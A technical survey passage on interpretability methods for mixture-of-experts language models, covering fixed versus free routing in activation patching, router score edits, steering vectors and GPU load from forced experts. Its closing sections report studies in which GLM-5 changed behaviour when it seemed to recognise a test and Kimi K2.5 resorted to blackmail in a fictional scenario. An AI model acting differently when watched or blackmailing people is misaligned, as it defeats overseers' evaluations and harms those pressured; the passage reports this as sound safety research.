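Attribution patching in effect assumes that the same experts run after the patch. An exact patch can either keep that assumption by reusing the expert choices recorded in the corrupted run (fixed routing) or drop it by letting each router after the patch select experts again (free routing).

A third run separates the two parts of the total effect:

$$m_{\text{free}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} = \underbrace{(m_{\text{fixed}} - m_{\text{corrupted}})}_{\text{routing held}} + \underbrace{(m_{\text{free}} - m_{\text{fixed}})}_{\text{changed routing}}$$

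A fourth run can use the unpatched activation with the expert choices from the free run. The values here are invented:

| Activation | Expert choices | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | From the corrupted run | −1.0 |
| Patched | From the corrupted run (fixed) | 1.0 |
| Patched | Chosen again (free) | 1.6 |
| Corrupted | From the free run | −0.8 |

The total effect of the patch on $m$ is 2.6, of which 2.0 occurs with routing held fixed and 0.6 comes from changed routing. The new expert choices without the patched activation raise $m$ by only 0.2. The other 0.4 appears only when the newly chosen experts process the patched activation. The share due to routing therefore depends on which runs the researcher compares.

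In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) measured this interaction in the small model OLMoE-1B-7B by rounding the KV cache to 4 bits rather than by patching. Changed routing raised the model's prediction loss by 0.0175 when the rest of the computation used the rounded cache, and by 0.0092 when it used the original cache. Over five repeats, routing accounted for about 31% of the damage on average. That percentage is weak evidence about patching, because rounding disturbs every token slightly, while a patch makes a large change in one place.

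Reporting only the average effect of routing can hide large effects that nearly cancel out. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, Gu found that changed routing increased the loss by 0.204 through some tokens and reduced it by 0.182 through others, cancelling about 90% of the increase.

Fixed routing needs a precise definition. Gu held both the chosen experts and their gates fixed. Routing replay usually fixes only the chosen experts and recomputes their gates, so results labeled "routing held" still include part of the router's response. It also matters which run's routing is replayed, since restoring the clean run's experts would itself be a patch.

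On a split model, every rank that routes the token needs the record. Under plain tensor parallelism this is every rank in the group, but with data-parallel attention it is usually only the rank handling the request.

Free routing shows what the model would do with the patched value, but when router scores are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap experts. Fixed routing removes that source of noise but may make experts process inputs the router would never have sent them. Fixed routing is usually better for claims about what a particular expert contributes, and free routing for claims about the model's behaviour. Reporting both takes only one more run per patch.

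### Expert-aware causal tracing

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed routing to test whether a successful patch of a whole MoE block can be traced to one expert. The paper studies Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral 8x7B, which runs two of eight.

The prompts came from CounterFact, a set of factual statements. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", $m$ is the score for "Virginia" minus the score for the wrong answer "Milan". The corrupted run used the same text but added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. Lu and colleagues kept facts that each model clearly got right and for which the noise clearly disrupted the answer. This gave 256 facts per model, with 128 for choosing a layer and an expert and 128 held out for testing that choice.

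They first patched the clean output of each MoE block at the last token and measured the rescue, $m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$. This selected layer 44 in Qwen3 and layer 19 in Mixtral. At the selected layer, they calculated each expert's contribution $c_e$ as the block's output minus the output without that expert. The other experts kept their gates and no replacement ran, so $c_e$ is the expert's gated output, or zero if the router didn't choose it. The patch for one expert is

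$$\delta_e = c_e^{\text{clean}} - c_e^{\text{corrupted}}$$

which they added to the block's output in the corrupted run. To be a candidate, an expert had to be active in at least half of the first 128 facts, and they picked the candidate with the highest average rescue. On the held-out facts, they compared it with other experts that the router had chosen for the same prompt.

| Average on 128 held-out facts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
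|---|---|---|
| Rescue by the whole MoE block | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Selected expert | Expert 69 | Expert 6 |
| Rescue by that expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounted for 51.4% of the layer's rescue. Its patches were specific to each fact, since patches from other facts gave an average rescue of −0.032. Its advantage over another active expert with a similar gate shrank from 0.459 to 0.188 when both patches had the same length, so part of the effect came from the size of the expert's output. Expert 69 won in all 25 combinations of fact split and selection threshold.

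In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active expert. But the pair that the router chose in the clean run was specific, with a rescue 0.303 higher than the average for random pairs from the same layer. Patching only the whole block would have shown a clear rescue in both models without revealing this difference.

The 51.4% is a share of what layer 44 restores, which is only a small part of the loss. In Qwen3, the noise lowered $m$ by about 5.7 on average. The whole block at layer 44 recovered about 16% of that loss, and expert 69 about 8%. It never made the correct word the model's top choice. Expert 69 was also active in 116 of the 128 held-out facts, so it is unlikely to store any particular fact. It may do something more general near the end of the model, such as strengthening the word that earlier layers already found.

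The study's method applies to larger models better than its numerical results do. On DeepSeek-V3, a team can get each $\delta_e$ by recomputing the experts' gated outputs from values saved in both runs, then add it to the finished block output. The study also gives a good reason, in any mixture-of-experts model, not to treat a successful block patch as evidence for a single expert's role.

It doesn't show how often one expert dominates, or why one model has a specific expert and the other a specific pair, because the two models differ in training, vocabulary and number of experts. Like Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 runs eight small experts per layer, but it also has a shared expert, which neither tested model has and which might account for much of a block's rescue. Testing pairs as well as single experts would take 28 more patches per layer, or 1,624 per token over all 58 layers.

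### Patching studies above 100 billion parameters

Little patching work on very large models has been published. Desai and colleagues experimented on tensor-parallel models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they steered the models and read out predictions from middle layers rather than patching activations. The closest match is a study by Du and colleagues that covers nine mixture-of-experts models, including GPT-OSS-120B.

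They gave each model a mathematics solution and asked whether its latest step was correct. They copied router scores, MoE outputs or the residual stream from 290 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions into runs on other solutions. After they changed the router scores, the model selected experts in its usual way. They used the model's preference for "incorrect" over "correct" as $m$.

In GPT-OSS-120B, a simple classifier could tell correct from incorrect steps using only the router scores, with an AUROC of 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Replacing the scores in every layer moved the model's judgement more than patching the residual stream at one layer did, but scores from an incorrect step moved it no further towards "incorrect" than scores from a correct step (difference −0.01, interval −0.04 to 0.03). Patching the residual stream at a single layer did transfer information about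 whether a step was correct, with differences of 0.23 on correct solutions and 0.17 on incorrect ones.

This is the best evidence so far that changed routing can have a large effect in a model of this size without carrying the information under study. A free-routing patch could therefore shift the output for reasons unrelated to the researcher's hypothesis. The study provides little evidence about split models, though, because GPT-OSS-120B fits on one 80 GB GPU. Most of its weights use about four bits each, so the model takes up roughly 60 GB.

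Studies that switch experts off have used larger models. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this in vLLM with Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters. They masked 16 experts at a time in the router, so other experts took their place. Of six groups that seemed to serve a language or skill, only the Arabic group passed all their tests. Masking it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 in a 4-bit version on one GPU and by 1.81 at 16 bits with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs. This agreement suggests that neither the precision nor the split distorted this average increase, but errors on individual prompts could still have cancelled out.

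Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for experts that ran in languages where a model answered a question correctly but not in languages where it failed. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. Switching off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts made the models fail on over 40% of the questions.

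Both studies measure something different from what the patches of Lu and colleagues measure, because masking an expert removes its contribution and also brings in a replacement. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the masked expert's contribution with whatever the replacement adds. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published activation-patching study of a model split across several nodes, and none that separates fixed from free routing in a model with more than 100 billion parameters.

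## Steering by adding vectors and by forcing experts

Steering repeats a change at many tokens, often throughout a response, to shift the model's behaviour, whereas activation patching changes a value in one run to test what that value does. In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can add a vector to the residual stream, as in a dense model, or edit the router's scores to make chosen experts run or prevent them from running. Adding a vector is simple on a model split across nodes, but it changes which experts run afterwards. Forcing an expert to run is more direct, but it can overload the GPU that holds that expert.

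### Making a vector and choosing its strength

The usual recipe starts with pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a polite and a rude reply to the same question. The researcher records the residual stream at the same layer for both kinds of text, averages each kind to get $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$, and scales the difference to length one:

$$v = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}$$

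A hook then adds $\alpha v$ at the chosen layers and tokens. Each pipeline stage adds the vectors for its own layers. Within a stage, every tensor-parallel rank adds the same vector to its copy of the residual stream after the all-reduce, because adding it before would multiply it by the number of ranks.

The same $\alpha$ can be a strong push at one layer and a weak one at another, because the stream's length varies between layers and models. Setting the strength as a percentage of the stream's typical length avoids this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a search over eleven sets of six layers, each at 4%, 8% and 12% of the median length. The search kept the setting with the largest effect among those that lowered accuracy on a question-answering test by at most five points. Without steering, the model produced a certain marker on 98.2% of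 test questions and 4.4% of ordinary chats. With one direction at 8%, steering towards "deployment" lowered the first rate to 76.0%, and steering towards "evaluation" raised the second to 23.6%. If the six additions point the same way and the stream's length stays about the same, 8% at each layer adds up to nearly half the stream's length by the last one.

The choice of which tokens to steer affects both the result and the test for side effects. In *Steering Under Compression* (2026), steering only the last position left accuracy on the MMLU exam flat at every strength, while steering all positions cut it from 0.80 to 0.36. The flat result is misleading because a multiple-choice answer takes one forward pass, so last-position steering is applied only once. The study therefore measured damage on 200 school mathematics problems with written solutions, where steering acts on every generated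 token.

Larger models may also be harder to steer. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports an informal test in which the usable range of steering strengths shrank as models grew. The test steered models against well-known facts, which the author suspects does more harm than steering them against a vaguer belief.

### Measurements on split dense models

Desai and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, split by tensor parallelism over four 48 GB GPUs in one node. They used multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, computed the vectors at the token where the model gives its answer letter, and varied $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the model's preference for the target answer against $\alpha$. The mean slope was 0.702.

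That average is close to the best result rather than a typical one. At layer 35, the slope was 0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.55 for Qwen3-14B and 0.49 for Qwen3-32B. Steering had almost no effect in layers before the 20th. Beyond a strength of 1.5, the effect levelled off and the text became slightly less fluent. Raising the preference by 0.3 took a strength of about 0.35 at layer 35 of the largest model and 4 to 6.5 at deeper layers. The deeper-layer figures are probably extrapolations, because they lie well outside the range used for the fits. The results also include slopes for layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers, so at least some of the labels are wrong.

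The paper's best-known figure, a speed-up of up to 41 times, is for reading activations rather than steering. Desai and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to earlier layers to see which word scores highest at each one. For 100 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, their system took 4.0 seconds and the baseline took 166. The baseline, their own version of an older tool, ran the model again for each layer, while their system stores the activations during one pass and scores them all at the end. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from avoiding repeated passes, so a team that already captures activations in a single pass shouldn't expect a similar speed-up.

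All five models were dense, so the slopes don't show what happens when a vector also reaches a router.

### How a vector changes the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores a normalised copy of the stream, $u = w \odot x / \rho$. Here $\rho$ is the root-mean-square size of the numbers in $x$, $w$ is a list of learned scales, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. Adding $\alpha v$ to $x$ changes the raw score $z_i = u \cdot e_i$ of expert $i$ by roughly

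$$\Delta z_i \approx \frac{\alpha}{\rho}\, d_i, \qquad d_i = (w \odot v)\cdot e_i$$

if the change in $\rho$ is small. Experts whose router vectors point along the scaled steering vector gain, and others lose. In a router that simply takes the eight highest raw scores, the ninth expert overtakes the eighth when

$$\alpha > \rho\,\frac{z_8 - z_9}{d_9 - d_8}$$

provided $d_9$ is larger than $d_8$. With $\rho = 2$, a gap of 0.05 between the scores and a difference of 0.1 between $d_9$ and $d_8$, the threshold is 1. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the same eight experts run, and at 1.1 one of them has changed. A graph of behaviour against strength may therefore have jumps for a single prompt even if the average over many prompts looks smooth.

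Adding a steering vector in a mixture-of-experts model changes the input to the experts that would have run anyway and sends some tokens to different experts. The vector also changes the output of attention, which changes the residual stream again before it reaches later routers.

As with patching, a team can separate the two parts by steering once with the expert choices fixed to those from the unsteered run and once with free routing. These two runs are enough for a multiple-choice question, because the result is a single token.

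In longer responses, the steered text soon differs from the unsteered text, so the recorded expert choices no longer match its tokens. One solution is to run a finished response through the model as a prompt and compare its probability under each condition. To generate new text with routing held fixed, the engine can run two passes for every token, an unsteered one to get the expert choices and a steered one that replays them. This roughly doubles the work, and each kind of pass needs its own KV cache.

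A vector can also be built to have little effect on the next router. DeepSeek-V3's router has 256 vectors of 7,168 numbers each. Removing the projection of $v$ onto the span of these vectors (after multiplying them by $w$) leaves at least 6,912 dimensions. If the edited vector still steers the model, the effect doesn't depend on directly changing that router's choices. The method can't cover the whole model, because the routers of 28 layers could already span every dimension of the stream ($28 \times 256 = 7{,}168$). Even with fewer layers, later blocks would turn the edit into new changes that do affect the routers.

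### Editing the router's scores

The more direct method leaves the stream alone and changes the scores just before the router selects experts. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, first convert the raw scores to log-probabilities $r_i$. They then raise the experts in a set $A_+$ above the current maximum and lower those in a set $A_-$ below the current minimum:

$$r'_i = \begin{cases} r_{\max} + \varepsilon & i \in A_+ \\ r_{\min} - \varepsilon & i \in A_- \\ r_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

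Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The model then selects experts and computes gates from the new scores as usual. The edit works as long as it forces in no more experts than the router can choose and leaves enough others to fill the remaining places.

Forcing an expert to run also changes its gate, the weight on its output. Suppose a router picks two of four experts, whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Normally the first two run, with gates of 0.625 and 0.375. If the edit forces the fourth expert, that expert gets the same probability as the first, and the second expert doesn't run. The first and fourth experts then each have a gate of about 0.5, even though the router originally gave the fourth a tenth of the first's probability.

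Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, also tried a gentler version:

$$z'_i = z_i + \lambda\,\sigma_z$$

where $\sigma_z$ is the standard deviation of the layer's raw scores for that token. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an expert near the cut-off gets in and one far below it usually doesn't.

In DeepSeek-V3, raising an expert's score just above the layer's maximum doesn't guarantee that the expert runs, because the group rule can exclude even the highest-scoring expert. DeepSeek-V3 therefore needs a different edit.

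Adding a large number, such as 10, to the expert's bias $b_i$ would force the router to select it, because the scores lie between 0 and 1. The gate uses the score without the bias, so an expert with a score near zero would run but contribute almost nothing. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether to raise its gate as well. The biases are stored in a list that the router reads for every token, so changing the list in place should work even inside a CUDA graph. The change would apply to every request in the batch and would have to be made on every rank that routes tokens.

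### Forcing experts to improve other languages

In the middle layers of four mixture-of-experts models, text in other languages tended to go to the same experts as its English translation. The closer the match, the better the model understood the language. Bandarkar and colleagues edited the routers to test whether the shared experts caused the better performance. If so, pushing other languages towards those experts should help.

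To find the experts for a task, they compared how often each expert ran on English mathematics or medical text with how often it ran on general text. They selected the experts whose rate was more than about 0.3 higher on the task text, then promoted them in the middle layers on questions in other languages. They ran the edited models in vLLM.

| Model | Experts promoted (mathematics, medicine) | Mathematics, 10 languages | Medicine, 13 languages |
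|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22, 23 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12, 2 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9, 6 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The gains are small but appear in all six combinations, and the paper reports them as statistically significant across languages. Results for individual languages vary much more. With GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics accuracy rose by 9.6 points in Swahili and fell by 2.8 in Chinese. English accuracy fell slightly in four of the six cases. Bandarkar and colleagues chose the threshold and the type of edit separately for each model. This can inflate gains of one or two points if the choices were based on the same questions used to measure the gains.

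Most other edits failed. Switching experts off never improved accuracy, and doing so at random or in every layer reduced it substantially. Moving slightly outside the chosen layers turned the gains into losses. Promoting language-specific experts in the early and late layers at the same time mostly cancelled the gains. This sensitivity supports the paper's account of the middle layers, but it also means a setting found for one model is unlikely to work unchanged on another.

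For mathematics in GPT-OSS-20B, the best edit surprisingly forced experts to run on every token, although some of them normally ran on as few as 35% of English mathematics tokens. The edit worked on this model, but on a larger model split across many GPUs, an edit of this kind creates the load problem described below.

### Suppressing experts to shorten reasoning

Wang and colleagues edited routers to reduce overthinking, in which a model finds the answer and then keeps checking it. They had a language model label each sentence of the reasoning with one of six roles, such as planning, deriving or checking. For each role, they identified the experts that ran more often in those sentences than elsewhere. They then used separate development questions to choose which of these sets, and how many experts, to edit.

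The experiments covered four models on four benchmarks. Every selected edit suppressed experts associated with planning, and the number of generated tokens fell in all 16 combinations, by a median of 30.4% and at most 63.3%. Accuracy stayed the same or rose in 14 cases and fell by at most 0.5 points in the other two. Suppressing the same number of random experts made responses longer in 14 of the 16 cases, so the result depends on which experts are suppressed. Asking the model to be brief reduced the token count less than the edits did in every case.

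Suppressing the experts for other roles didn't work. On 100 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results were:

| Experts suppressed | Change in generated tokens |
|---|---|
| Planning (200 experts) | −22% |
| Restating earlier results | +1% |
| Checking | +5% |
| Deriving new results | +52% |

Suppressing the deriving experts more strongly reduced accuracy to 40%. Suppressing the checking experts removed some expressions of doubt, but the model still planned and carried out new rounds of checks.

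Two further tests on Qwen3.6 explain why planning matters. In the first, Wang and colleagues split each response at the model's first answer. Steering only before that point changed little, with the first answer coming after 422 tokens instead of 441. Steering only after it gave the full saving and raised accuracy from 84% to 97%. In the second, they restarted the model from 314 points after the first answer, with and without the edit. Without the edit, the model's next plan was to wrap up in 23 cases and to try a new approach in another 23. With the edit, it planned to wrap up in 68 cases and to try a new approach in 11.

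This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between experts and sentence types, but it doesn't prove that the suppressed experts carry out planning. Other experts replace them and may cause part of the effect. The labels also come from a single language model, with no check against human labels. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the method works as well on larger ones.

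Much smaller models allow cleaner tests of single experts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 very simple experts per layer. Blocking one expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 33.7%, and also blocking 99 similar experts lowered it no further. Blocking experts for numbers or linking words had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Checking how often an expert runs therefore helps avoid wrongly concluding that it has no role.

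They also found that edits in the same layer can interfere. Pushing the router towards the time expert raised the probability of time words by 567%, but only by 41% when they also pushed it towards a geography expert in that layer. When they instead combined the time expert with an expert three layers later, the increase was 513%. Their edit moved the token's position in the router's space, which changes every expert's score in the layer. Editing individual scores may therefore interfere less.

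### The load from a forced expert

Suppose a layer has 256 experts spread over 32 ranks, eight per rank, and the router sends each of 4,096 tokens to eight experts. That makes $4{,}096 \times 8 = 32{,}768$ token-expert pairs, or 1,024 per rank if the load is even.

Now a hook forces expert 40 for every token. That expert processes 4,096 tokens instead of the usual 128. The other seven choices per token make 28,672 pairs. Spread evenly over the other 255 experts, they come to about 112 each, so the rank's load is

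$$4{,}096 + 7 \times 112.4 \approx 4{,}883$$

which is 4.8 times the average. The other 31 ranks have slightly less work than before, but they have to wait for this one before the layer can finish. Under DeepSeek-V3's group rule the figure is about 5.5, because the forced expert's group is always among the four that the router keeps, and its neighbours on the same rank therefore also get more tokens.

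The effect on total running time depends on how many layers the edit covers. If one of DeepSeek-V3's 58 MoE layers takes 4.8 times as long, the total expert computation takes about 7% longer. Forcing an expert in all 58 layers could make that computation take up to 4.8 times as long.

Dividing the experts over more GPUs makes the imbalance worse. In general, for $N$ experts, $k$ choices and $P$ ranks, the overloaded rank has

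$$\frac{P}{k}\left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{P}-1\right)\frac{k-1}{N-1}\right]$$

times the average load. The number of tokens cancels out, so a smaller batch doesn't reduce the imbalance. It does reduce the rank's absolute load, from 4,883 pairs to 610 for a batch of 512 tokens, which helps if the rank is running out of memory for intermediate results. In small batches, a GPU also spends most of its time reading expert weights, so uneven token counts cost less time.

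Spare copies do reduce the imbalance, if the engine divides the forced expert's tokens evenly among them. The table assumes that each copy is on a different rank and that the rest of the load is even:

| Layout and edit | Busiest rank compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 8 ranks, one expert forced for every token | 1.9× |
| 32 ranks, same edit | 4.8× |
| 256 ranks with one expert each, same edit | 32× |
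| 32 ranks, four copies of the forced expert | 1.9× |
| 32 ranks, a copy on every rank | 1.0× |
| 32 ranks, one copy, forced for 10% of tokens | 1.4× |

If every rank has a copy of the forced expert, it works much like DeepSeek-V3's shared expert. One expert takes 88 MB at two bytes per parameter, so copying an expert in one layer adds little memory, while copying one in each of the 58 layers adds 5.1 GB per GPU. A team could run practice prompts to let vLLM's load balancer create the copies, then turn off further changes for the experiment.

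The last row suggests mixing steered requests with unsteered ones, a remedy that needs no extra memory. Suppression hardly creates the problem. The 200 planning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B average about four per layer out of 128, so suppressing them gives the others only about 3% more tokens. Adding a vector to the stream has a similar effect to forcing, but milder, because it pushes every steered token toward the same experts.

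### Steering GLM-5 and reading Kimi K2.5

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have studied much larger models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Z.ai's GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters. The developers of vLLM-Lens cite Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5 changed its behaviour when it seemed to recognise a test, and that Kimi K2.5's written output showed awareness of being tested. They didn't find the same in smaller models. In a fictional scenario where Kimi K2.5 could resort to blackmail, it mentioned in about a quarter of runs that it might be in a test. It was about as likely to blackmail in those runs as in the others.

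*UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith), an AI-generated news summary, reports that the institute's team also edited GLM-5's activations. Following a method from Anthropic, the team took the difference between activations for texts about evaluation and activations for texts about real use, and added the resulting vectors at all layers at once. They wanted to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether it then behaved worse. The team also checked mathematics and tool-use scores to make sure that steering hadn't broken the model.

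For comparison, the team made control vectors from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress test awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to none, and the model often wrote that it was being evaluated. Some effects reversed as the steering strength increased.

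*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card, Anthropic's report on one of its own models. In Anthropic's tests, suppressing one representation of being tested led to moderately more misaligned behaviour and made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested. Smith reports that the institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test. But if a sentence about bookshelves can produce the same shift, a single vector's effect isn't evidence that its intended meaning caused the change. A study at this scale needs many control vectors of the same length, built in the same way and tested in both directions.

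In a mixture-of-experts model such as GLM-5, changed routing might explain why the controls had strong effects, because a vector added at every layer reaches every router, whatever the vector was meant to represent. Adding the book vector while replaying the expert choices from the unsteered run would test this. If the change in blackmail mostly disappeared, the vector would be acting mainly by changing which experts the model uses.
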